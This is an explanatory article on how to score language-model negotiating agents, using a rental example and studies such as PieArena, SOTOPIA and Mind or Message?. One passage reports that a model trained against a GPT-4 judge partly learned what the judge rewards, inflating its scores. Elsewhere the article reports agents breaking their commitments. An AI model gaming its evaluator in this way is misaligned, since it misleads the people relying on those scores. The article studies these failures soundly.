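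In a negotiation over a single price, any price that both sides can accept splits the whole surplus between them, so the average share of surplus they capture together depends only on how often they agree. The price determines how much each side gets. Bergemann and colleagues call this division "surplus share", which is different from the share of available surplus in the table. They multiply an agent's portion of the gains in its deals by its agreement rate, so that failed negotiations count as zero. As a buyer, o3 took 47.2% of the gains in its deals and agreed in 98.0% of negotiations, for a score of about 46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 24.3% and agreed in 86.4%, for a score of 21%.

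### Distance from the Pareto frontier

A tester can plot the two sides' scores on a graph and measure the straight-line distance from a deal to the nearest frontier deal. The split gives each side 20 points less than the trade, so the distance is the square root of 20² + 20², or about 28 points.

This measure only detects waste, so the trade, the lopsided trade and the capitulation all have a distance of zero. In some games it can't even detect waste. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes a scenario called "Nice or Die", from a competition for negotiating programs, that has only three possible deals. One is fair but gives both sides a low score, and each of the others heavily favours one side. All three are on the frontier, so every possible agreement has a distance of zero.

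Both sides also may not prefer the nearest frontier deal. A high rent, a two-year lease, some repairs and a July start give 75/35. The closest deal on the frontier is 95/30, which would leave the tenant with no gain. The lopsided trade, at 90/50, would help both sides but is slightly further away. The distance therefore doesn't measure what the two agents could still have gained together.

### The Nash product

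Joint efficiency, surplus and distance all depend on how large each side's points are. If the tester doubles every number in the tenant's table, including the reservation value, the tenant's preferences stay the same, but the best total becomes 230, reached with a low rent, and the joint efficiency of the original trade falls from 100% to 91%. Giving both tables the same maximum, as in the rental, makes the totals easy to compare, but this is only a convention and doesn't mean that a point is worth as much to the landlord as to the tenant.

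The mathematician John Nash avoided this problem in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He asked which deal two rational bargainers should reach, and set four conditions, or axioms, for the answer:

- No other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Rescaling one side's points doesn't change the chosen deal.
- Removing deals that the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change it either.

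Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four, which is to choose the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values. This deal is called the Nash bargaining solution. The proof assumes that the sides can also agree to a lottery between deals, but a tester can calculate the product for any table of points. In the rental, the trade has the highest product of all 81 deals, at 40 × 40 = 1,600. The product is 60 × 20 = 1,200 for the lopsided trade and 20 × 20 = 400 for the split. Doubling the tenant's points doubles all three products, so their order stays the same.

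The product rewards both a larger total and a more even division of it. The solution also depends on what each side could get elsewhere, so it isn't always an even split of the points. If the landlord's reservation value rises to 60, the trade's product falls to 10 × 40 = 400, while the lopsided trade's is 30 × 20 = 600, so the landlord's better alternative now justifies a higher rent. Some theorists reject the fourth axiom. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a condition that leads to a deal where both sides get the same fraction of the most they could have gained. In the original rental, that deal is again the trade.

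The split gives each side half of what it gains from the trade, but the product of the two gains is only a quarter as large. Taking the square root converts the score back to points, with 40 for the trade, about 35 for the lopsided trade and 20 for the split. A tester must also exclude deals in which either side loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the games where both reservation values are 75, every deal is a mistake and the split is worse than the trade, yet the product would be 625 for the split and 25 for the trade.

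In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the product of the two sides' gains to score 160 buying and selling tasks, some of them apartment rentals. They divide each gain by the largest possible joint surplus, then multiply the two results together and by 4, so that a deal that achieves the full surplus and shares it equally scores 1. In the rental, the trade would score 1, the lopsided trade 0.75 and the split 0.25. They combine this number with other measures because it doesn't distinguish a failed negotiation from a deal that gives one side nothing, or penalise agents for stalling. Their overall score gives 20 points for any deal that neither side should refuse and up to 80 for its quality, and shrinks by 1% with each further round.

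By that formula, a split agreed in the first round would score 40 out of 100. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 42.3. Its deals averaged 67% of the maximum surplus, so the score is not the percentage of available value it captured. A combined score like this can rank models, but it is hard to interpret without its components.

Liu and colleagues counted a deal as both efficient and fair if it was close to the frontier and the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus was at least 0.20. The lopsided trade would narrowly miss this threshold, since 0.75 × 0.25 is about 0.19. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier more often than GPT-5.4 (21.2% against 14.5%), but many of its deals were lopsided, and the two models reached efficient and fair deals about equally often.

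Evenness alone is a poor measure of cooperation, because the trade, the split, and a deal that gains each side only one point are all equally even. Evenness also has to be calculated game by game. If half the games end at 90/50 and half at 50/90, both sides average 70 even though every deal was lopsided.

### Scoring correct refusals

Most of the measures above give meaningless results in games where no deal is acceptable to both sides. If each side's reservation value is 75, the available surplus is 140 − 150 = −10. The trade leaves the pair 10 points worse off than no deal, but the formula gives it 100% of the surplus. The split leaves them 50 points worse off and gets 500%.

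In games with no acceptable deal, a lower agreement rate is better, but pooling them with the other games hides this. In the rental specification, two models play 192 games with acceptable deals and 96 without. A pair that makes no mistakes therefore has an agreement rate of 67%, lower than the 100% of a pair that signs a deal every time. The overall score of Liu and colleagues has a related problem. It gives about −2.6 to any game without a valid deal, so an agent that correctly walks away does no better than one that signs at a loss.

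The tester should therefore report the refusal rate separately, as the share of these games that end without a deal. The tester should also record which side mistakenly agreed to a loss, because a single rate for the pair would hide any difference between them. In the games of this kind that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 as the buyer agreed to a loss for itself only 0.1% of the time, while its counterparts did so 5.0% of the time.

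A high refusal rate isn't enough either, because an agent that never agrees to anything also refuses every bad deal. *PieArena* first tested 232 models on the sale of a site where the buyer demanded full freedom to change its use and the seller insisted on keeping it as it was. Only 149 models correctly ended all six of their games without a deal. Those 149 then negotiated a job offer where good deals existed, and only 20 reached a valid deal that benefited both sides in all six games.

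### Comparison with a random acceptable deal

To judge whether a joint efficiency of 78% shows skill, a tester can compare it with the average result of every deal that both sides would accept. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used this baseline. In the rental, 40 deals leave both sides above 30 points. Their average total is about 109, which is a joint efficiency of 78% and 62% of the surplus. Agents that always meet in the middle do worse on both measures than they would, on average, by picking one of these deals at random, and 26 of the 40 deals have a higher total than the split.

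They couldn't have done this, since neither knows which deals the other can accept. Agents that match the baseline have at least avoided capitulation. But they haven't shown that they can find trades or shared preferences, because a random acceptable deal sometimes includes these. For example, 17 of the 40 deals have a July start, and three are on the Pareto frontier.

The baseline changes with the scenario. If the reservation values rise to 50, only six deals are acceptable, and their average joint efficiency is 89%. A pair that scores 85% would then be below the baseline, but well above it in the original game. The average share of surplus hardly changes, at 62.5%, which is another reason to prefer share of surplus to joint efficiency.

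### A minimum set of results

Since no single number is enough, a report on a test like the rental should include at least the following:

- for games with an acceptable deal, how often the agents reached one that left both sides above their reservation values
- each side's average gain, counting no deal as zero, and how often each side capitulated
- the average share of the available surplus, counting both failed talks and capitulations as zero, next to the figure for a random acceptable deal
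- the smaller side's share of the gains, averaged over the games in which both sides gained
- for games without an acceptable deal, how often the agents refused

Suppose the four deals in the table were the results of four games. The agents made joint progress in three of them. The landlord gained 47.5 points on average and the tenant 15, and the tenant capitulated once. The average share of surplus is 62.5%, about the same as for random acceptable deals. A tester who reported only the average joint efficiency, 87.5%, would have given a much better impression of the results.

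The Nash product is a useful addition for ranking agents by a single number. The distance from the frontier adds little for a small game like this one.

### Goals without point tables

Many conflicts have no natural point table. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin et al., 2025) gives the example of two friends camping in the cold with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. They might agree to take turns, but nobody can calculate how much of each friend's goal this achieves.

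*SOTOPIA* (2023) introduced a widely used test for such conversations. It gives two agents a situation, a character each and private social goals, then lets them talk. A language model scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goals. The model also rates six other things: how believable the agent was, what happened to the relationship, what the agent learned, whether it kept its secrets, whether it followed social rules, and how it did financially or materially.

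*SOTOPIA* originally used GPT-4 as the judge and examined how far it could stand in for human judges. A follow-up, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to get higher goal scores from GPT-4. Human raters agreed that the model had improved, but GPT-4 significantly overestimated how much of their goals the trained agents achieved, and the gap between its scores and the human ones grew as training went on. In a set of hard scenarios, people gave the best trained model 4.29 and an agent based on GPT-4 5.25, a larger difference than in GPT-4's own scores. This is probably because the model partly learned what the judge rewards. If a model judge supplies the training signal, people or a different judge should do the final evaluation.

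Newer judges give consistent results. Hwang and colleagues found that the average goal score from GPT-5-mini varied by only about 0.13 points between repeated runs. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so only a comparison with human ratings or known payoffs can show whether its scores are right.

The usual practice of averaging the two agents' scores also hides unequal outcomes. If one friend keeps the blanket and scores 10 while the other gets 4, the average is 7, the same as if both had scored 7. Hwang and colleagues' results show this problem in practice. They trained a small agent to consider what its partner was thinking, and paired it with untrained models of different sizes. When a 32-billion-parameter partner replaced a 7-billion-parameter one, the pair's average goal score in the hard scenarios rose from 4.96 to 5.40. But the small agent's own score fell from 3.95 to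 3.48, so the average rose only because of the stronger partner's score, which must have been about 7.3, compared with 6.0 for the weaker one.

Researchers still use the test on current models. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash had average goal scores between 7.92 and 8.66 in the hard scenarios, depending on the setup. These scores aren't comparable with those of Hwang and colleagues, who averaged both agents' scores instead of evaluating one participant at a time.

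Goal scores can be hard to interpret, as in one scenario where the agent wants to buy a tile for about $14. In ten conversations, the buyer opened with a lower offer and eventually paid between $14.50 and $16. The judge scored these about 8 out of 10 on average. In two others, the buyer also opened low but then withdrew, and scored 3. These scores are reasonable if $14 was only a target, because the buyer who completed the purchase paid slightly more than it had hoped. But if the buyer had nothing to gain from paying more than $14, it gave in ten times and was right to withdraw twice. Anyone writing a goal in words should therefore specify what the agent wants and when it should give up.

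A tester can use the rental to check a judge before relying on it. The judge reads the conversation and both goals, described in words without the points, and scores each side separately. It should rate the trade above the split for both sides, and the capitulation below no deal for the tenant. A judge that prefers the split because both agents compromised is rewarding the appearance of cooperation. Even if the judge passes, people should score a sample of the conversations that have no points table.

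### How people feel about the result

People also care about things that neither a point table nor a goal score measures, such as whether the other side treated them fairly. The standard questionnaire for this is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published in *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?* (2006). They first asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them in a negotiation, and sorted the answers into 20 categories. From these they developed 16 questions, which people answer on a seven-point scale. Four questions cover each of the following:

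- the outcome, such as whether the terms were satisfactory
- the self, such as whether the person lost face or felt competent
- the process, such as whether the counterpart listened
- the relationship, such as whether there is a good basis for dealing with the counterpart again

In their validation study, these answers predicted people's decisions about future negotiations better than the economic results did. Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff similarly found in 2009 that people who felt better about their job offer negotiations were more satisfied with their jobs a year later and less inclined to leave, while the economic terms they had obtained made no apparent difference. A landlord and tenant who will deal with each other for three years have similar reasons to care about more than the points.

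But these feelings can't replace the points. The landlord and tenant don't see each other's tables, so they may be just as pleased with the split as with the trade, or even more pleased if the split felt fairer. A high rating shows that people were content with the deal, but not that they found the best one available.

The inventory is most useful when an agent negotiates with people. A language model can also fill it in, but there is little reason to treat its answers as reports of feelings. Zhan and colleagues describe work on predicting satisfaction with the outcome and perceptions of the partner from the conversation instead. *PieArena* had a model judge rate each agent's reputation, and found that agents with better ratings than their counterparts tended to get a smaller share of the gains, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical gap in reputation. The difference was small, but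 it suggests that a ranking by points alone may favour agents that others would rather not deal with again.

People should complete the questionnaire before they learn the other side's payoffs. A tenant who was happy with 50 points may feel differently after learning that both sides could have had 70.

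## Scoring the moves: concession, trade and capitulation

Two landlord agents can reach the same deal in different ways. One offers full repairs because they cost it little, and asks for a longer lease in return. The other gives in to whatever the tenant last asked for and happens to end up with the same terms. Both get the same final score, so the tester also has to score each offer.

### From transcript to path

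In the rental test, a program can look up what each formal offer was worth to each side. In free text, the tester first has to extract the offers, and many will be incomplete. If a landlord writes only "I could do full repairs", a sensible rule is to carry over the other terms from the landlord's previous offer. The table shows a short negotiation scored this way.

| Offer | Terms | Points (landlord/tenant) | Change from that side's last offer |
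|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord 1 | High rent, three years, no repairs, July | 100/10 | |
| Tenant 1 | Low rent, one year, full repairs, June | 5/95 | |
| Landlord 2 | High rent, three years, some repairs, July | 95/30 | −5/+20 |
| Tenant 2 | Low rent, two years, full repairs, June | 25/90 | +20/−5 |
| Landlord 3 | High rent, three years, full repairs, July | 90/50 | −5/+20 |
| Tenant 3 | Middle rent, three years, full repairs, July | 70/70 | +45/−20 |

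The landlord accepts the last offer. On a graph with the landlord's points on the horizontal axis and the tenant's on the vertical axis, the landlord's offers start at the lower right, the tenant's start at the upper left, and they meet at 70/70. All of the landlord's offers lie on the Pareto frontier. The tenant's first two offers fall short of it, because a July start would have given each side 5 more points.

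One offer can combine several changes. In its last offer, the tenant gave up 20 points on the rent and 5 on the lease, and the landlord gained 20 on each. The tenant also moved the start date to July, which gained each side 5 points. Scoring each issue separately shows which of these changes lost the tenant points.

### Six kinds of move

The computer scientists Koen Hindriks, Catholijn Jonker and Dmytro Tykhonov sort moves into six classes by how a new offer changes both sides' scores. In the examples below, the landlord's previous offer, worth 70/30, was a high rent, a two-year lease, some repairs and a June start.

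| Move | Mover's score | Counterpart's score | What the landlord changes | New offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Falls | Rises or stays the same | Full repairs | 65/50 |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls or stays the same | Three-year lease | 90/25 |
| Nice | Stays the same | Rises | Middle rent and three-year lease | 70/45 |
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises | Full repairs and three-year lease | 85/45 |
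| Unfortunate | Falls or stays the same | Falls | May start | 65/25 |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same | Nothing | 70/30 |

A trade across issues often counts here as a fortunate or nice move, because the landlord gives on one issue and gains on another in the same offer. A tester who counts only concessions would therefore miss some of the most cooperative moves.

The names describe effects rather than intentions. If a landlord suggests May, it gives up 5 points and might think it is doing the tenant a favour, but the tenant loses 5 too. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes talks in which a police officers' union and a city hall realised that both wanted the police commissioner fired, and quickly agreed on it. If either side had "conceded" the point, both would have been worse off.

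### What a concession costs and what it gives

From an opening offer worth 100 points to the landlord and 10 to the tenant, the landlord can bring the tenant to 50 points in several ways. Full repairs lower the landlord's score by 10 points, a middle rent with some repairs lowers it by 25, and a low rent lowers it by 40. The tenant gains 40 points each time, so among these options a landlord who gives up more doesn't help the tenant more. A one-year lease also lowers the landlord's score by 40 points, but raises the tenant's by only 10.

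The tester therefore learns little from the size of a concession without comparing it with the counterpart's gain. Dividing the counterpart's gain by the mover's loss gives 4 for full repairs, 1.6 for the middle rent with some repairs, 1 for the low rent and 0.25 for the one-year lease. Rescaling either point table would change these ratios but not their order.

A landlord who knew both tables would concede on repairs first, then on rent and finally on the lease. Its offers would follow the frontier from 100/10 through 90/50, 70/70 and 50/90 to 10/100, and later concessions would give the tenant fewer points for each point the landlord lost. *Quantitative Concession Behavior Analysis and Prediction for Decision Support in Electronic Negotiations* describes the same pattern, in which successive concessions hurt the conceder more and help the counterpart less. An agent that concedes readily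 at first and reluctantly later may simply have run out of concessions that hurt it little.

A common summary measure leaves out the counterpart's gain. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, define an agent's concession rate as

(best possible score − lowest score it offered to take) / (best possible score − its score in the counterpart's favourite deal).

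The rate is 0 for an agent that never moves from its favourite deal and 1 for one that offers the counterpart everything. In the rental, the landlord scores 100 under its own favourite deal and 10 under the tenant's, a difference of 90 points. A landlord who offers full repairs gives up 10 of those points, so its rate is 10/90, or 0.11. One who offers a low rent instead has a rate of 0.44, though the tenant gains no more from the low rent than from the repairs.

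The rate also doesn't count acceptances. In the negotiation above, the landlord's rate is 0.11 and the tenant's is 0.33, because the landlord accepted 70 points without ever offering to take so few. The tester should therefore report the final deal as well. The rate can show attempted capitulation. With a reservation value of 30, any rate above 0.78 means the agent offered a deal it should have refused, even if the counterpart turned it down.

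### Concession over time

The timing of concessions matters too. Faratin and colleagues describe three families of tactics that a program can use to choose its next offer, and a tester can compare a language model's sequence of offers with those the tactics would produce.

Time-dependent tactics follow the clock. In a version that Baarslag and colleagues use, the agent asks for a score of

low + (high − low) × (1 − t^(1/e)),

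where t is the share of the time that has passed, and high and low are the top and bottom of the range over which it will concede. The number e sets the shape of the curve. The table shows the landlord's target as it moves from 100 points to its reservation value of 30.

| Tactic | e | Halfway | After 90% of the time | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.2 | 98 | 59 | 30 |
| Linear | 1 | 65 | 37 | 30 |
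| Conceder | 2 | 51 | 34 | 30 |

An agent using the Boulware tactic, named after a General Electric executive known for making unions a single firm offer, concedes little until the deadline is near. All three tactics end at the same point, so the total conceded by the deadline doesn't distinguish them.

Resource-dependent tactics base concessions on how much of some resource other than time is left. A landlord with five interested tenants is under little pressure to concede to any of them, but the pressure rises as tenants drop out.

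Imitative tactics copy the counterpart's concessions. Suppose a tenant raises its rent offer from $800 to $880, and the landlord last asked for $1,100. A landlord that copies the change in proportion multiplies its own price by 800/880 and asks for $1,000. One that copies the amount lowers its price by $80 and asks for $1,020. A third variant averages the counterpart's changes over several turns, so a single odd offer has less influence.

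An agent can also mix tactics by taking a weighted average of their prices. If the landlord's time-based tactic gives $1,080, its imitation tactic gives $1,000, and the time-based tactic has three times the weight, the landlord asks for $1,060.

Imitation is harder with several issues, because an agent sees only what a concession is worth to itself. If the landlord gives up 40 points to offer a one-year lease, the tenant may see a gain of only 10 and return a favour of that size, which looks like a poor response to the landlord. A tester who has both tables can see that the tenant did reciprocate, and that the landlord chose a concession that lost it far more than the tenant gained.

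### Who should yield next

The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for deciding which side should make the next concession. In the form that Endriss (2006) gives in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, each side calculates how much of its potential gain it would lose by accepting the other's offer:

(gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer.

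The side with the lower result concedes, and if the results are equal, both do. The concession should be large enough that the other side has to concede next.

Suppose the landlord's offer is worth 90 points to the landlord and 50 to the tenant (90/50). The tenant asks for a low rent, a three-year lease, some repairs and a July start, worth 55/70. Subtracting each side's reservation value of 30 leaves gains of 60/20 from the landlord's offer and 25/40 from the tenant's. The landlord would lose 35 of its 60 points (58%) by accepting the tenant's offer, and the tenant would lose 20 of its 40 (50%) by accepting the landlord's. The tenant should yield because it would lose the smaller share.

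The economist John Harsanyi later gave a justification for the rule. Holding out gets the landlord 60 points if the tenant gives in and nothing if the talks fail, while accepting guarantees it 25. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the landlord believes the chance of failure is below 58%. The tenant's limit is 50%, so it can tolerate less risk.

The rule is equivalent to comparing the Nash products. The tenant yields because 20/40 is greater than 25/60, or equivalently, because 60 × 20 is greater than 25 × 40. The side whose offer has the lower product always yields, so two agents that follow the rule end at the deal with the highest product, which is 70/70 in the rental.

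In this example, the tenant can move straight to that deal, accepting a middle rent in return for full repairs, and still get 70 points while the landlord gets 15 more. Under Endriss's two-agent protocol, this is a concession because it is better for the counterpart, though a definition that required the tenant to lose points would exclude it.

The agents can't apply the rule reliably themselves, since each would need to know the other's points, but the tester can apply it afterwards. By this standard, an agent that often yields when the other side should is conceding too easily. The standard applies only while both offers leave both sides above their reservation values. It is also imperfect near the end of the negotiation, where Endriss notes that an agent can sometimes gain by standing firm when the rule requires both to yield.

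### Labelling what agents say

A record of the offers leaves out threats, appeals to fairness and questions. To count these, a tester can have a language model label the transcript, then compare a sample of its labels with a person's. Yao and colleagues did this for 2,880 rounds of their resource game. The model found fairness appeals in 17.4% of rounds, threats in 2.4%, and agents volunteering information about their own projects in 55.7%.

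The researchers compared the judge's labels with human ones on 40 rounds using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 for threats, 0.66 for fairness appeals and 0.45 for volunteered information. It was only 0.30 for whether the agents had repaired a misunderstanding, with repairs marked in 40% of rounds in the judge's labels and 15% in the human ones.

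Even the high figure for threats is uncertain, because the human labellers found threats in only two of the 40 rounds and the judge found them in three. If the judge had missed one of those two rounds and flagged another instead, kappa would have fallen to 0.36. To measure rare behaviour, a tester should supplement the human-labelled sample with rounds that probably contain it.

Polite or principled language is also a poor substitute for cooperative offers. Agents appealed to fairness in 23.6% of the rounds where they missed the best joint result without ordering too much, and in 11.9% of the rounds where they reached it. This doesn't show that the appeals did harm, since agents may talk about fairness because they are already stuck.

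For questions, it matters whether the agent uses the answer. Chen and colleagues studied conversations in which one character invites another on a weekend trip and is refused. Qwen3.8-Flash asked about the other's existing plans in 9 of 15 conversations when it ran through its tool interface and kept its earlier reasoning, compared with 2 of 15 in ordinary conversation. The original invitation always failed, but the model obtained concrete plans for a later trip in 13 conversations with the tool interface and retained reasoning, compared with 6 without them. In selected emotional-support conversations with Qwen and DeepSeek, the agent in the same setup drew out new information through targeted questions in 13 of 18 cases, but used it to give concrete help in its next reply in only 7.

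A program can check some behaviour without a judge:

- **Deference to the first proposal.** Yao and colleagues checked whether agents accepted a proposal that told them what to take, which usually came in the opening message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%. In the first round of games with fixed projects, agents followed 20.4% of such proposals exactly, and about three-fifths of those cases led to the best joint result. Deference is therefore not always a mistake, but the agents usually had too little information to know.
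- **Repetition.** When the same scenario continued for several rounds, pairs almost never repeated an allocation that had ordered too much and so earned nothing. But after a round that worked without being the best available, they repeated it 29.2% of the time. Within a single negotiation, repeating an offer is a silent move, even if the agent rephrases it.
- **Keeping to stated plans.** If a landlord calls an offer final and then improves it, the program can flag the contradiction once it has extracted the statement.

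Detecting broken commitments in free text still requires a judge. Yao and colleagues counted a broken commitment when an agent publicly committed to something specific and then did something else without announcing the change. Announced changes don't count, since an agent that learns something new should be free to revise its offer. The judge found broken commitments in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of rounds in which the pair ordered too much. Its kappa was 0.63.

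### Telling a reasoned concession from agreeableness

An agent may concede because it has found a good trade, or because it tends to agree with whoever pushes. A direct test is to hold the agent's goal constant and change how the counterpart behaves. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker ran 13 negotiating programs against two simple scripts, a hardliner that repeats its favourite offer until time runs out and a conceder that steadily lowers its demands. They sorted the programs into four types by their concession rates.

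| Type | Behaviour | Example | Rate against conceder | Rate against hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Concedes only to the conceder | Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Inverter | Concedes mainly to the hardliner | Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Conceder | Concedes to both | Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Competitor | Concedes little to either | Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A matcher comes closest to reasoned cooperation, since it concedes when the other side does. An inverter is worrying as a negotiator for someone else, because it gives ground when the other side is stubborn and takes advantage when the other side is generous.

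However, differences in the length of the talks can make a tactic appear responsive when it isn't. The standard linear tactic, which depends only on time, scored 0.43 against the conceder and 1.00 against the hardliner because the talks with the conceder ended sooner. For the same reason, Baarslag and colleagues classify the Boulware tactic as an inverter although it ignores what the other side does. Comparing concessions after the same number of rounds, or having the script refuse every deal until the last round, removes most of this effect.

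A high score doesn't mean an agent is cooperative either. In a later test that included eight competition finalists, Baarslag and colleagues found that agents scored better against the conceder the less they conceded, and concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in score. The winner, HardHeaded, had a concession rate of only 0.04. Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to score slightly higher, because any deal was better than the zero they got without one, though giving in completely in the rental would be capitulation.

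These were programs with fixed strategies. To test a language model as the landlord, the tester can script a tenant that makes the same demand for a low rent, a one-year lease and full repairs in several ways:

- without giving any reason
- with an empty reason, such as that it would really like these terms
- with a relevant reason, such as that the heating has failed
- with an offer to accept a three-year lease in return

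A merely agreeable landlord concedes about as much in every version. A landlord that reasons about its goal should hardly respond to the empty reason, and should concede more when it gets something in return. For example, if it accepts a low rent and full repairs in exchange for a three-year lease starting in July, it ends up with 50 points. The relevant reason is a harder case because the landlord may sensibly infer that the tenant values repairs highly, but it still needs something in return before it also lowers the rent.

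The tester can also keep the tenant's messages the same and change how many points the landlord loses by agreeing to full repairs. The landlord loses 10 points in some of the 12 versions of the rental and 40 in others. If it agrees equally readily in both cases, it isn't considering the loss. Asking it what it thinks the tenant cares about can help explain the result. A similar test is useful in debates, where an agent may give up a correct answer just because others disagree.

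Do, Yoon and Jung (2026), in *MIND*, tested whether yielding depends on the stakes. Groups of two to four agents, all using GPT-4.1 mini, planned trips together, and each agent had a private score from 1 to 10 for how much each preference mattered. In one version, the agents showed how much they cared through their tone, guessed how much the others cared, and then chose to push, compromise or yield. Agents got their way on proposals of low importance (1 to 3) 43.9% of the time in an ordinary debate and 20.8% in this version. For proposals of high importance (9 or 10), the rate rose from 66.2% to 76.1%.

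The agents in that version therefore yielded more selectively. But their instructions told them to compare the stakes, so the result doesn't show that the model would do this unprompted. The rules may also explain some of the link between importance and success, because the agent with the highest importance score won automatically if a group didn't agree within three rounds. Do and colleagues also describe two ways this selectivity can fail, but they give no figures. Agents end in deadlock when they express their own priorities without assessing those of the others. If they only assess the others' priorities, they give in even on what matters to them.

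## Finding out why agreements leave value unclaimed

Language-model agents now reach agreement in nearly every negotiation, but often miss a deal that would be better for both sides. The final score shows how much value they missed but not why. A landlord and a tenant who compromise halfway on every issue may not have shared their priorities, or may have misread each other's. They may also have understood each other but overlooked a trade that would benefit both, or accepted the first tolerable offer. These failures need different remedies, so a tester has to tell them apart.

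### An audit of 160 negotiations

In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations between agents from two model families. They generated 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts and ran each one four times. They had the models swap roles, and either told them to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed them to misrepresent them.

Every scenario had five issues with five options each. Two issues were integrative, one was distributive, one was compatible, and one mattered little to either side. Each side could score up to 100 points and had a reservation value of 30. A program scored all 3,125 possible deals in each scenario, so the researchers knew exactly which better deals the agents had missed.

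The pairs agreed in 96.2% of the games, after about six turns on average. The table compares their deals with the average of all deals that both sides would have accepted.

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option on the compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The agents lost slightly less joint value than random choice would have, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. On the other two measures, they did no better than random.

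Two of these measures are strict, because they count a deal as a miss even if it is one point short of the frontier or one option away from the best on the compatible issue. The loss of a fifth of the joint value is therefore a better guide to how badly the agents did. But missing the best option on the compatible issue is hard to excuse, because the agents had nothing to trade there and only had to notice that they wanted the same thing.

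Dishonesty explains little of the loss. Agents told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value, and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Freezing the transcript

To find out what the agents could have understood, Li and colleagues gave a language model each complete transcript, the list of issues and a private table of points. The model then had to infer the counterpart's top priority, ranking of the issues and reservation value, as well as any compatible issue. The researchers repeated this with one thing changed at a time, for 2,880 readings in all. Because the conversation stayed the same, a consistent change in the answers had to come from what the researchers changed.

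From a negotiator's position, the reader identified the counterpart's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the reservation value were off by 22.9 points on average, although the right answer was always 30. It was about as confident in its wrong answers about the top priority as in its right ones, so a tester can't use confidence to find the mistakes.

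The most revealing test changed the reader's own points. The reader was an outsider with its own stake in similar deals, because changing a negotiator's points would have made them inconsistent with its earlier offers. The outsider identified a party's top priority 66.6% of the time when it shared that party's priorities, and 51.6% of the time when its priorities were inverted. The readers were partly attributing their own priorities to someone else, which psychologists call projection.

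Other changes mattered less. When the researchers rewrote the counterpart's messages in an assertive tone, the reader identified the top priority 52.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an accommodating tone. Describing the counterpart as senior or junior did not change this figure, though readers estimated a senior counterpart's reservation value to be about one point higher.

Projection can hide a good trade. In the rental, the landlord gains 40 points from a three-year lease instead of a one-year lease, and loses 10 from full repairs. If the landlord assumes that the tenant has the same weights, it will think that the tenant loses 40 points from the longer lease and gains only 10 from the repairs. The landlord may then never offer repairs in exchange for the longer lease, because it expects the trade to leave the tenant 30 points worse off, when the tenant would actually be 30 points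 better off.

If both sides have similar priorities, an agent can appear to understand its counterpart just by projecting its own priorities onto it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposed priorities.

Li and colleagues also asked the reader model what the counterpart believed about the negotiator's top priority. Its answer matched the counterpart's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. However, the same model answered for both sides, so it was partly predicting its own reading of the same text. Repeating the test with a different reader model would show how much of the result depends on this.

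The audit doesn't establish that misunderstanding caused most of the loss. When the researchers divided the pairs by how accurately the reader judged the two sides' preferences, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value and the other half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half found the best option on the compatible issue more often, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8%. A noisy measure of understanding would make any real link look weaker, but other causes could still explain much of the loss.

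### The same errors in people

People make similar mistakes. In two studies reported in *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many never noticed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. Negotiators who judged the other side's interests more accurately did better.

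*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments on this failure and calls it the lose-lose effect, because both sides end up with less than they could easily have had. According to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, the review found that the parties missed a shared preference in about one in five agreements. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson with eight issues, on two of which both sides wanted the same outcome. In that simulation, 39% of pairs missed the shared preference on at least one of the two. If the misses were independent, the rate per issue would be about 22%, close to the review's figure.

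The agents in the audit missed the compatible issue far more often, in 76.6% of deals. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since more options on an issue make it easier to miss the best one. But the human results show that a miss rate close to random choice isn't inevitable.

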